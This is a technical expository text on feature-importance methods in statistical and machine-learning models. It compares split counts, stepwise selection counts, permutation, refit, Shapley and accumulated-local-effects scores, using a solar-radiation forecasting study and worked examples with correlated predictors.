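At high correlations, the measured ratios are far below the formula's predictions. At depth 3, correlation makes almost no difference. At depth 10, the ratio is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance there must have another cause. Caraker and colleagues get a better fit for stumps by multiplying $\rho^2$ by about 0.6, which is close to the 2/π that a single split captures. They describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

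All these measurements used a learning rate of 1, although the argument for the split counts assumes a small one. The stump calculation suggests that the ratio would be much closer to 1 at a learning rate of 0.1, but the table can't confirm this.

There is some evidence for concentration at lower learning rates. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured importance with SHAP scores, using groups of five equally important predictors. At a correlation of 0.9, importance became more concentrated as they added trees to a single boosted model, but not when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

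The effect was modest, however. For a single model with about 15,000 trees, the spread of scores within each group, as a fraction of the group's average, rose from 0.17 with no correlation to 0.26 at a correlation of 0.9. If one predictor in a group of five had all the importance, this fraction would be at least 2. These boosted models therefore favoured some members of a group but were far from putting all the importance on one.

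The same paper confirms that boosting alternates between equal twins if each step fits a straight line to one predictor. It suggests three reasons why real boosted trees depart from this: splits use thresholds, deeper trees combine predictors, and random subsets of predictors can lead to one twin being selected more often by chance. It also gives a calculation in which boosting returns to the predictor it used first, but that predictor is the only one that affects the outcome, so returning to it is correct and doesn't show a bias towards an arbitrary choice.

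### Why humidity and direct radiation change places

In the solar study, low-level humidity ranks above direct radiation in the stepwise lists and below it in the tree lists. Bakker and colleagues attribute the stepwise order to the high correlation between global and direct radiation, which means direct radiation adds little once global radiation is in the model. The same happens in the example, where $X_3$ comes second because the other twin adds only 0.19.

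Their explanation for the tree-based methods is that different branches of a tree are independent. Global radiation can be important in one branch and direct radiation in another, so both are important in the tree as a whole.

This can hold for the two kinds of forest, whose trees have many branches. In the example, the unused twin becomes competitive at the third level. But the forests also drew a random third of the predictors at each split, so global radiation was unavailable at about two thirds of the splits, and direct radiation could often take its place. We can't tell the two causes apart from the published rankings. Retraining the forests with every predictor available at every split would help, because direct radiation should drop in the ranking if the random subsets were responsible.

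The explanation can't hold for gradient boosting, where direct radiation also ranks second, with humidity fifth. The boosted trees had a depth of 1, so they had no lower branches in which direct radiation could become important. Bakker and colleagues also list no random selection of predictors for this method.

The learning rate of 0.1 is a likelier cause. This is an inference from the stump calculation, and Bakker and colleagues did not test it. A variant of the example shows how it could work. Suppose global radiation has a coefficient of 1.1, direct radiation 0.9 and humidity 1. The two kinds of radiation have a correlation of 0.9, humidity is independent of both, and the noise is the same as before.

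- **Stepwise selection with two steps:** Humidity enters every fit, because it adds 1 once either kind of radiation is in the model, while the other kind adds at most 0.23. Global radiation enters about 96% of the fits and direct radiation about 4%. The ranking is humidity, global radiation, direct radiation.
- **Boosted stumps with a learning rate of 0.1:** After a first stump on global radiation, the next best split gains 1.96 on direct radiation and 0.64 on humidity. The two kinds of radiation take turns for several trees before humidity comes in. They share 3.8 of variance almost equally, against 1 for humidity, so both rank above it.
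- **Boosted stumps with a learning rate of 1:** The second stump goes to humidity. Global radiation has by then taken 2.32 of the 3.8, and direct radiation would need more than two thirds of the rest to rank above humidity.

The stepwise order in this variant matches the order of the top three in the solar study's quantile regression list. Global radiation comes first in the other three stepwise lists, so direct radiation was probably rarely selected in its place there.

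The real boosted models fitted the gradient of the pinball loss, so their exact gains would differ from the variant's. Each tree used a random half of the cases, which could also have helped the splits alternate between the two kinds of radiation. But as in the variant, a small step on global radiation leaves most of direct radiation's gain in place.

Another possible cause is that direct radiation has a threshold effect, for example by separating clear skies from cloudy ones, which trees can use more easily than a linear formula can. But the neural network could also have used such an effect, and direct radiation isn't in its top ten. Retraining the boosted model with a learning rate of 1 would help decide between the two causes. If small steps are the cause, direct radiation should fall towards or below humidity, whereas a threshold effect should keep it near the top.

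## Why the rankings cannot be compared directly

The stepwise and tree rankings are based on different scores, so they would be hard to compare even if retraining explained direct radiation's place in the tree lists.

### Five differences between the scores

The scores have different units. A selection count is a number of fits, split improvement is an amount of squared error (for the boosted models, error in predicting the gradient), and the generalized forest's score is a weighted share of splits. Google's course on decision trees has a quiz question about a similar case, in which one feature's total split score is larger than another feature's split count. The correct answer is that this comparison doesn't show either feature to be more important.

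The scores also have different targets. The quantile forest's score reflects the average outcome, whereas stepwise quantile regression picks predictors that help over all 49 quantiles together. Changing the target can change a ranking even when the measure stays the same. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) used SHAP to rank the inputs of several quantile models. The correlation between two boosting models' rankings was 0.83 at the 0.05 quantile but 0.58 at the 0.01 quantile, so at least one model's ranking must have changed with the quantile.

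Some methods can use more predictors than others. In the solar study, a stepwise fit could select at most five predictors (six in the parametric regressions), while the tree-based methods could use all 34. A predictor that was sixth best in every fit would have a selection count of 0 in quantile regression, but a forest could still rank it sixth. The candidate predictors can also differ. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, found that location was the second most important group of predictors in their neural networks. Location could not appear in their quantile forest's ranking because they trained a separate forest for each weather station and gave it no location predictors.

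Bakker and colleagues also pooled the fits differently, counting selections for the stepwise methods and averaging improvements for the trees. Suppose predictor A improves the forecast by 100 units in the 90 winter fits and in no others, while predictor B improves it by 5 units in all 360 fits. If the procedure selects each predictor whenever it helps, B ranks higher by selection count (360 to 90), but A ranks higher by average improvement (25 units to 5).

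Finally, ranks leave out the distances between scores, so a narrow lead in one list looks the same as a wide lead in another.

### Why rescaling to 100 does not help

Software often puts different scores on what looks like a common scale. The R package caret, which trains many kinds of models through one interface, rescales every importance score to a maximum of 100 by default. For a linear model, the underlying score is the absolute value of the t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error). For a random forest it is permutation importance, and for boosted trees it is the reduction in loss. For a support vector machine classifier, which has no built-in score, caret measures how well each predictor separates the classes on its own, without using the fitted model.

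Debian's *varImp.train.R* subtracts the lowest score from all the scores, divides by the highest result and multiplies by 100, so the top predictor always gets 100 and the bottom one 0. Ridgeway's gbm package instead scales the scores to sum to 100. The table applies both methods to invented scores for four predictors over 360 fits.

| Predictor | Fits that kept it | Squared error removed | Count, top = 100 | Error, top = 100 | Count, sum = 100 | Error, sum = 100 |
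|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global radiation | 360 | 820 | 100 | 100 | 38 | 60 |
| Relative humidity | 340 | 100 | 94 | 10 | 36 | 7 |
| Direct radiation | 200 | 420 | 50 | 50 | 21 | 31 |
| Ozone | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

If scores are scaled so that the highest is 100, direct radiation gets the same score, 50, for its count and its squared error. If they are scaled to sum to 100, it gets 21 on one measure and 31 on the other. The tie also depends on including ozone. If the analyst left ozone out and the other scores stayed the same, caret's method would give direct radiation 0 for its count and 44 for its squared error.

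### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Ranks at least have the same unit, and three statistics are common for comparing them. The Spearman correlation uses the difference $d_j$ between predictor $j$'s two ranks. For $p$ predictors without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of predictors. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

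$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{p(p-1)/2}$$

Both are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The top-$k$ Jaccard overlap ignores order within the top $k$. It divides the number of predictors that are in both top lists, $A$ and $B$, by the number that are in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A long tail of unimportant predictors can make the Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau misleadingly high. Suppose two models rank 34 predictors in the same order, except that the first model's top five are the second model's sixth to tenth, and vice versa. The models share no top-five predictors, so the Jaccard overlap is 0, yet the Spearman correlation is 0.96 and Kendall's tau is 0.91. For the ten leading predictors alone, they would be −0.52 and −0.11.

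The Spearman correlation between two rankings can be fairly high even when the models don't order the lower-ranked predictors consistently. If two models agree on which ten predictors belong at the top, but order those ten and the other 24 at random within each group, their correlation still averages 0.62.

### Overlaps in the solar study

Bakker and colleagues published only the top ten predictors in each ranking, so we cannot calculate a correlation over all 34. The table instead shows how many predictors each pair of top tens has in common. Two random lists of ten would share about three.

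| | Truncated normal | Quantile regression | Quantile neural network | Quantile forest | Generalized forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Truncated normal | | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quantile regression | | | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Quantile neural network | | | | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Quantile forest | | | | | 10 | 7 |
| Generalized forest | | | | | | 7 |

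On average, pairs of stepwise lists share 7.5 predictors, pairs of tree lists share 8, and mixed pairs share 6.1. The two forests share all ten, and their rankings of those ten have a Spearman correlation of 0.95 and a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Quantile regression and the quantile forest share six, a Jaccard overlap of 0.43.

An analyst can find out how much of a disagreement comes from the measure by applying two measures to the same model, and how much comes from the model by applying one measure to two models. The Dutch table contains no clean comparison of either kind.

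The two forests come closest to the first kind, because they are similar models with different scores. grf-labs' depth-weighted split count and the quantile forest's score (probably split improvement) produced almost the same ranking, which suggests that the choice between them mattered little here. But both scores depend on where trees split, so their agreement doesn't show how a selection count would have ranked the same predictors.

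Quantile regression and the quantile forest differ in model type, importance measure and how many predictors they can include, so their overlap of six predictors can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Similar measures don't guarantee similar rankings either. Gradient boosting and the forests all score predictors by tree splits, but gradient boosting shares only seven predictors with each forest, compared with eight with the gamma regression.

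A top-ten list also doesn't distinguish a predictor in eleventh place from one in last place. This may matter for aerosol optical depth, since Bakker and colleagues describe the aerosol predictors as of medium importance in the tree-based methods.

The models could explain at least one of the differences. Total cloud water ranks third in every tree list and is missing from every stepwise list. A possible reason, inferred here rather than found by the study, is that cloud water is very skewed, often near zero and occasionally large. Suppose half of all hours have no cloud water, the amounts in the other half follow an exponential distribution, and any amount of cloud water reduces radiation equally. A single split then explains all the variation in radiation, while the best straight line explains only a third.

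The neural network's list is evidence against this. A neural network can represent a threshold, yet total cloud water isn't in its top ten. Its ranking is also a selection count with five places per fit, so cloud water may be missing because cloud cover and humidity contain some of the same information.

### Applying one measure to several models

Two studies from 2026 used SHAP for every model, which removes most of the differences between scores. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* used 5,964 shipments of medicines and other health supplies to predict whether each travelled by air or surface. It compared logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and gradient boosting, all with the same 47 predictors.

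Across all 47 predictors, the Spearman correlations between models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. The top-five Jaccard overlap averaged only 0.44, or roughly three shared predictors out of five, and varied from 0.11 (one shared predictor) to 1.00 (all five). As in the example with 34 predictors, the models' rankings matched mainly on the unimportant predictors.

The rankings didn't divide exactly by model family. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks gave much of the importance to the destination country, especially Nigeria and Zambia. The largest neural network, like the tree models, gave more importance to quantity, price and weight.

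Some of the disagreement between models is due to chance, since even a single model's ranking can change when it is retrained. When the freight study retrained each model on new random splits of the data, the average top-five overlap between retrainings was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for one of the small neural networks. The comparison between models used scores averaged over 20 retrainings, which removes much of this noise, so the overlap of 0.44 between models probably reflects real differences.

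Retraining also showed that the predictors at the bottom of a ranking can lower its correlation with another ranking. The tree models had the most stable top fives, but their full rankings were less stable than those of logistic regression (correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, compared with 0.92) because predictors with almost no importance kept changing places.

Chance affects rankings most when predictors are closely correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data and examined four pairs of tumour measurements with correlations of at least 0.96. The order within each pair flipped in 28% to 48% of the comparisons between models. When two model families rank such a pair differently, the difference may be due to chance rather than to the family or the importance measure.

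The other study, *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models from five families on 96 experiments. The models predicted the diameter of very fine fibres from the solution's concentration, the voltage, the flow rate and the distance to the collector. Concentration ranked first in every model, and the study describes the average Spearman correlation of 0.584 as moderate agreement.

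That agreement comes entirely from the models ranking concentration first. If two models both put concentration first and order the other three predictors at random, their expected correlation is 0.6. The study also reports a top-three agreement of 0.778. If this is the average share of top-three predictors that two models have in common, it is also the value expected from the same random ordering.

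Readers can also work out the individual ranks from the published averages and standard deviations. Flow rate came second in ten models and last in eight, while voltage came second in nine and last in nine. Distance came third in 15. An engineer who trained only one of these models could easily have concluded that flow rate was either the second most important setting or the least important, depending on the model.

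Models can rank features differently even when they make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between SHAP explanations from models that gave the same yes-or-no answers, using 24 datasets. In 35% of them, the Spearman correlation was below 0.5. Models from the same family mostly agreed, but models from different families, such as tree-based and linear models, agreed much less.

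Two models can both predict yes when one gives it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Models with the same output for every possible input have the same SHAP values, provided the analyst calculates them in the same way. The disagreement in SHAP values therefore comes from differences between the models that the yes-or-no predictions don't show.

### What agreement between models shows

When very different models all rank a predictor highly, it probably contains information that many kinds of models can use. The freight study recommends acting on predictors that lead in every model and treating one that leads in a single model as a hypothesis to check. This is sensible, but a predictor that doesn't lead in every model may still matter. For example, a model that can use thresholds might get useful information from cloud water that a linear model can't.

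Rankings can also agree because they are wrong in the same way. The correlations in Fröhlich and colleagues' simulation, for example, would lead both a random forest and forward selection to rank the same irrelevant predictors first, although the methods belong to different families and use different measures.

*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a paper on detecting poultry disease from sound, makes a similar point about constant background noise. If the noise happens to be correlated with the diagnosis in the training data, many models may rely on it, and their agreement makes it look like a robust signal.

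Adding more model families may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured how often two language models accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between families. With another, it was slightly higher between families. Language models are very different from weather regressions, so these figures don't transfer, but they show that models from different families can make many of the same mistakes.

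The seven Dutch methods all used the same weather model, stations and two years of data. Global radiation ranks high in all seven lists, which is good evidence that it helps correct that weather model's forecasts. The ranking is much weaker evidence about a different weather model, whose radiation forecasts might be worse. For electrospinning, evidence from outside the models also supports ranking concentration first, because concentration determines how thick the solution is and therefore how far the jet stretches. This evidence is more convincing than the agreement of 21 models trained on the same 96 experiments.

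### Does averaging the rankings help?

Researchers sometimes combine several rankings into a consensus. *Algebraic Comparison of Partial Lists in Bioinformatics* (2010) describes a method for incomplete lists that sorts predictors by how many lists they appear in and breaks ties by average position. For the seven Dutch top tens, this method ranks global radiation first, followed by low-level humidity, total cloud cover, low cloud cover and direct radiation. Direct radiation ranks below low cloud cover because it is missing from the neural network's list, even though it ranks between second and fourth in the other six lists and low cloud cover never ranks above fifth.

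Total cloud water ranks ninth overall, although every tree-based method ranks it third. It would rank seventh without the two parametric regressions, so its place depends on which methods the study included.

The same problem can affect a consensus ranking based on SHAP. In *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) ranked 808 predictors of where drug-carrying particles accumulate in the body. They ordered the predictors by median rank across logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, then retrained the models on the top 20. The table shows the area under the ROC curve on test data, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

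| Model | All 808 predictors | Top 20 by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| XGBoost | 0.874 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.839 | 0.724 |

The consensus list worked well for the two tree-based models but not for logistic regression. One likely reason is that when the tree-based rankings agree, they can outweigh the ranking from logistic regression. Logistic regression may also need more predictors to approximate a curved relationship, so its own top 20 might not have worked much better.

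A consensus of ranks also loses the distances between scores. *WISCA* (2025) criticises voting and position-based methods for ignoring how much each predictor contributes. It instead averages rescaled scores, giving less weight to uncertain or inaccurate predictions. That keeps some information about distance, but if the scores came from different measures, the average would have the same problem as the columns rescaled to 100.

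Averaging is most useful for removing chance differences between models of the same kind. When Caraker and colleagues averaged SHAP values over separately trained boosted models, arbitrary differences in how the models divided importance among correlated predictors tended to cancel out.

Averaging importance scores across models doesn't remove errors the models share, and even independent errors can bias the average. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, mainly for importance scores based on a rise in error. An imperfect model's error is higher than the lowest possible error, and the excess can bias its scores.

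Suppose two models' predictions differ from the best possible predictions by independent random amounts with a variance of 4. Each model has an excess squared error of 4, and averaging their importance scores does not reduce it. Averaging their predictions to form a combined model reduces the excess to 2. Paillard and colleagues found that scoring the combined model gave more accurate importance estimates, especially for flexible models, although the benefit varied between measures.

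The combined model's scores estimate how much each predictor can contribute to a good forecast. A forecaster has to score the gamma regression separately to learn which predictors it relied on.

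## Testing different models in the same way

Permutation, refit and Shapley importance can score a gamma regression, a random forest and a neural network in the same way, because they need only predictions, a loss and test data. Each method removes a predictor's information in a different way and measures how much the loss rises. In the solar study, the loss could be the pinball loss averaged over the 49 quantiles, and the test data could be the third of the record left out of each fit.

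The three-predictor example is simpler with squared error and a model that has learned the true formula, $X_1 + X_2 + 1.5X_3$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ again have a correlation of 0.9.

### Permutation importance

Breiman introduced this test for random forests in 2001, and others later extended it to any model. It has four steps:

1. Train the model once and compute its loss on the test data.
2. Shuffle one predictor's values among the test cases and leave everything else in place.
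3. Compute the same model's loss on the shuffled data and subtract the original loss.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

If $x_i^{(r,j)}$ is test case $i$ after shuffle $r$ of predictor $j$, the score over $R$ shuffles and $n$ cases is

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(r,j)})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

The test needs no retraining. With 34 predictors and ten shuffles of each, it takes 340 extra rounds of prediction per fit.

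In the example, shuffling $X_1$ gives each case another case's value. The difference between two independent standard normal values has a variance of 2, so the error rises by 2 for each twin and by 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 for $X_3$. The correlation between the twins doesn't affect these increases, because the model's coefficients stay fixed and no weight shifts to the other twin.

If a stepwise fit leaves out a predictor, that predictor's permutation importance in that fit is exactly zero. The average over the solar study's 360 fits would therefore reflect both how often the procedure selected the predictor and how much the predictor helped when selected.

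### Refit importance

This test, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, trains the model again without the predictor and compares the two losses on the same test data:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\big(y_i, f_{-j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without predictor $j$. Each fit requires one extra training per predictor, or 12,240 in total for 34 predictors and 360 fits. A stepwise method should also repeat its selection, so that another predictor can replace the missing one.

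Without $X_1$, the best model raises the coefficient of $X_2$ from 1 to 1.9. It loses only the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ can't reproduce, which has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. No other feature can replace $X_3$, so removing it raises the error by 2.25. That is half its permutation score, because a retrained model no longer uses $X_3$, while the model in the permutation test still uses its shuffled values.

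### Shapley importance

Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the predictors in a set $S$ lower the loss, compared with predicting a constant. Shapley importance works as follows:

1. Put the predictors in some order.
2. Add them one at a time and record how much each addition lowers the loss.
3. Average each predictor's contribution over all possible orders.

There are $p!$ possible orders of $p$ predictors, so the score is

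$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{o}\Big(v(B_{oj}^{+}) - v(B_{oj})\Big)$$

The sum runs over all orders $o$. $B_{oj}$ is the set of predictors that come before predictor $j$ in that order, and $B_{oj}^{+}$ is the same set with $j$ added.

$X_1$ adds 3.61 in the half of the orders where it comes before $X_2$ and 0.19 in the half where it comes after, so its average is 1.9. $X_2$ also gets 1.9, and $X_3$ adds 2.25 wherever it comes. The scores add up to 6.05, the total variance that the model explains.

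Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, point out that with squared error each of these additions is a refit score within a smaller model, so the Shapley score is a weighted average of refit scores. Analysts can sample subsets instead of using every one, but according to work that Verdinelli and Wasserman cite, the number of sampled subsets must grow in proportion to the number of cases, which can mean thousands of refits. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses Shapley values only as a benchmark in its simulations, partly because they require so much computation.

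SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance) is a version that needs less computation because it keeps one trained model and averages its predictions over possible values of the missing predictors. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs all of these tests on any model. Its version of SAGE samples random orders of the predictors and evaluates one subset per predictor in each order, plus the empty set once. For 34 predictors and 100 orders, that makes 3,401 subsets.

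### The same units can still give different rankings

All three scores are now in units of squared error. The table shows them for the example and for two variants with a smaller coefficient for $X_3$.

| Test | Each twin | $X_3$, coefficient 1.5 | $X_3$, coefficient 1.2 | $X_3$, coefficient 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 4.5 | 2.88 | 1.28 |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
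| Shapley | 1.9 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 0.64 |

With a coefficient of 1.5, $X_3$ ranks first in every test, but the size of its lead depends on the test: its score is between 1.18 and 12 times a twin's. With 1.2, the Shapley score ranks the twins first, while the other two tests rank $X_3$ first. With 0.8, only refitting ranks $X_3$ first. A common scale removes the difference in units, but an analyst still has to choose whether to measure the effect of wrong values for a predictor, the effect of not having the predictor, or its share of the credit for the whole forecast.

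### Formulas for linear models

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derived general formulas for the first two tests in linear regression. They take the square root of each score:

$$\sqrt{\text{PI}_i} = \beta_i\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(x_i)}, \qquad \sqrt{\text{LOCO}_i} = \beta_i(1-\Delta)\sqrt{1+c}$$

$\Delta$ sets how strongly the predictors overlap. Each predictor is its own independent variable plus $\Delta$ times the independent variable of every other predictor. Two predictors with a correlation of 0.9 have a $\Delta$ of about 0.63, so $\Delta$ is not the correlation itself. The other quantity, $c$, is the fraction of the removed predictor's coefficient that is added to the coefficient of each remaining predictor. For the twins it is 0.9, so the coefficient of $X_2$ rises to 1.9. After squaring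 and rescaling the twins to a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.19 again.

The refit formula depends on a conjecture about $c$. Bladen and colleagues inferred it by assuming that refit importance has an exact relationship with the t-statistic, then checked it by simulation. The conjecture is correct and follows from ordinary least squares. When a predictor is removed, each remaining predictor's coefficient changes by the removed coefficient times that remaining predictor's weight in a regression of the removed predictor on the others. For the correlation pattern in their model, that weight equals the conjectured $c$.

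The simulations covered ten values of $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.99, 3 to 12 predictors, and 20 to 2,000 cases, with 100 datasets for each combination. In linear regression, the measured scores matched the formulas almost perfectly, except in small samples. In random forests, the scores followed the same trends less closely. Permutation scores were clearly too low when the predictors were independent, and refit scores tended to be below the formula at low $\Delta$ and above it at high $\Delta$.

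Bladen and colleagues conclude that the formulas are reasonable approximations for forests. But they gave every predictor the same coefficient and the same correlation with the others, so the study could not test whether forests rank predictors correctly. They also used only outcomes that were linear in the predictors.

In a linear model, refit importance is proportional to the square of the t-statistic, so comparing caret's default rankings for linear models and random forests means comparing a refit-type score with a permutation score.

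### Shuffling creates cases that never occur

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that shuffling one of two correlated predictors tests the model on impossible cases. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. In the solar study, shuffling could combine strong direct sunlight with almost no global radiation. The model has no training data for such cases, so its predictions depend on how it extrapolates.

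One simulation had 2,000 cases and ten predictors of an outcome. The first five predictors each had a coefficient of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. A linear regression ranked the predictors correctly. A random forest and a neural network ranked the correlated pair above the other three predictors with a coefficient of 1, and often above a predictor with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the predictors were independent, the three models agreed on the ranking.

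Bladen and colleagues offer a different explanation for forests, which is that trees split early on correlated predictors because each can substitute for the other. That probably contributes, but it can't explain the neural network's ranking, since a neural network has no splits.

Hooker and Mentch also trained forests on data in which only the first of two correlated predictors affected the outcome. In regions with data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the first predictor. In the empty corners, where one predictor is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both. Shuffling moves many cases into those corners, so the irrelevant predictor appears to matter.

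In a variant where the correlated pair had a coefficient of 0.8, the pair's average rank fell toward the correct rank as the sample grew to 5,000 cases, but stayed above it at high correlations.

### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a predictor's values only with values that are plausible given the other predictors. Strobl and colleagues did this in 2008 by shuffling within groups of similar cases. Newer methods draw values from an estimated distribution.

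In the example, each twin's score becomes $2\beta^2(1-\rho^2) = 0.38$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the twins, and the score for $X_3$ stays at 4.5. These scores are twice the refit scores, so conditional permutation ranks the predictors in the same order as refitting. It requires no retraining, but it needs a good model of how the predictors depend on one another.

Burk and colleagues ran both versions on random forests. The outcome was $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$ but no effect of its own.

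| Predictor | Permutation | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 6.67 | 3.06 |
| $x_2$, irrelevant but correlated with $x_1$ | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| $x_3$ | 1.82 | 1.87 |
| $x_4$, irrelevant and independent | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Conditional permutation removes nearly all the importance of $x_2$, but it also more than halves the score of $x_1$. The original score for $x_2$ may not be entirely an error, because the forest probably used $x_2$ at splits where $x_1$ was unavailable.

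Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider the shrinking scores as serious a problem as extrapolation. In the example, $X_3$ would rank above the twins if its coefficient were over 0.44, although each twin has a coefficient of 1. As the twins' correlation approaches 1, their scores approach zero.

A low score is still correct for someone deciding whether to stop collecting a measurement. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this, but worry that users will read a score near zero as proof that the outcome doesn't depend on the predictor. They recommend dividing the refit score by the variance in the tested predictor that the other predictors don't explain. This gives 0.19/0.19 = 1 for each twin and 2.25 for $X_3$, the squares of their coefficients. But dividing by 0.19 makes any error in the refit score about five times larger, and at a correlation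 of 0.99 the factor would be 50.

### Measuring small changes instead

Accumulated local effects avoid both extrapolation and shrinking scores by changing a predictor only slightly. Zhu and Apley's basic version works like this:

1. Sort the cases by the predictor and divide them into intervals with equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, predict with the predictor at the lower and upper ends of its interval, keep the other predictors at their real values, and take the difference.
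3. Average the differences within each interval and add them up from left to right to get a curve.
4. Use the variance of the curve as the importance score.

In the example, the scores are 1, 1 and 2.25, regardless of the correlation. Averaging can hide interactions, so a fuller version links individual differences into many separate curves and measures the variance across all of them.

Zhu and Apley tested this version on three models with the same four predictors and 10,000 cases. They designed the outcome so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ should tie for first place, followed by $X_3$, while $X_4$ had no effect. $X_2$ and $X_3$ had a correlation of 0.9. All three models explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. The table gives the square roots of the scores.

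| Model | Permutation: $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ | Accumulated local effects: $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31, 2.32, 1.58 | 1.63, 1.63, 1.14 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.29, 2.04, 1.77 | 1.65, 1.56, 1.17 |
| Random forest | 2.29, 1.87, 2.01 | 1.69, 1.65, 1.24 |

Permutation importance ranks $X_3$ last of the three predictors in the neural network but second in the forest. Zhu and Apley attribute the difference to extrapolation, though an analyst could easily conclude that the two models use the predictors differently. Their explanation has some support, since the boosted trees and especially the forest predicted much less accurately than the network on new data with independent predictors. These results come from one training run per model, which Zhu and Apley describe as typical.

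In a smaller test, they trained 100 neural networks on separate samples of 200 cases with two strongly correlated predictors of nearly equal importance. The standard deviation of the permutation scores was 27% to 36% of their mean, compared with 10% to 12% for accumulated local effects. In the worst case for Shapley scores, one predictor got 0.689 and the other 0.005.

The new scores are also quick to compute. For about 17,000 hours of bicycle rental data, they took around three seconds per predictor on a laptop. In the larger examples, permutation with 50 shuffles took between ten seconds and a minute per predictor, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes.

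However, accumulated local effects measure how much a predictor changes the forecasts, not how much it improves their accuracy. If a model has fitted noise in a predictor, its forecasts will change with that predictor even if this makes them less accurate.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also reject ordinary shuffling. They propose two conditional tests and a restricted form of accumulated local effects, so the choice between the two approaches remains open.

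### Shapley credit for a predictor the model doesn't use

Suppose the outcome is $Y = X_1$, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. The best model doesn't use $X_2$, so permutation and refitting both give it zero. But $X_2$ explains 0.81 of the variance when added first and nothing more when added after $X_1$. Its Shapley score is the average of the two, 0.405 out of a total of 1, and $X_1$ gets the other 0.595.

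This is a serious flaw if the score is meant to show what a model uses. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that it is not an error if the aim is to divide shared information among the predictors that carry it, since $X_2$ would be valuable if $X_1$ were unavailable.

SAGE can avoid the problem by drawing the missing predictors' values independently of the known ones. $X_2$ then scores zero, but SAGE again tests the model on combinations of values that never occur.

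Verdinelli and Wasserman object more broadly that most of the subsets in a Shapley calculation give poor models that nobody would use, and they see no reason to count a predictor's performance in those models. They add that a refit score measures the rise in error when a predictor is dropped, whereas a Shapley score of 7.2, for example, has no such direct interpretation.

The Shapley average does have an advantage when predictors interact. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give the example $Y = ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent and a third predictor, $Q$, is correlated with $Z$. No predictor is useful alone, so testing them one at a time gives each a score of zero. If the correlation between $Q$ and $Z$ is 0.9, refitting gives 0.19 for $Z$, 1 for $W$ and 0 for $Q$. The Shapley scores are about 0.23, 0.64 and 0.14, with $Q$ getting some credit because it can partly replace $Z$.

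### Testing correlated predictors as a group

An analyst can also remove or shuffle correlated predictors together. Removing both $X_1$ and $X_2$ raises the error by 3.8, compared with 2.25 for $X_3$, so the pair ranks first, although each ranks far below $X_3$ when it alone is removed and the model is refitted. Shuffling the pair together raises the error by 7.6, compared with 4.5 for $X_3$. The shuffle must keep each pair of values together, so that a high $X_1$ is never paired with a low $X_2$. Since $X_3$ is independent of both, this creates no impossible cases.

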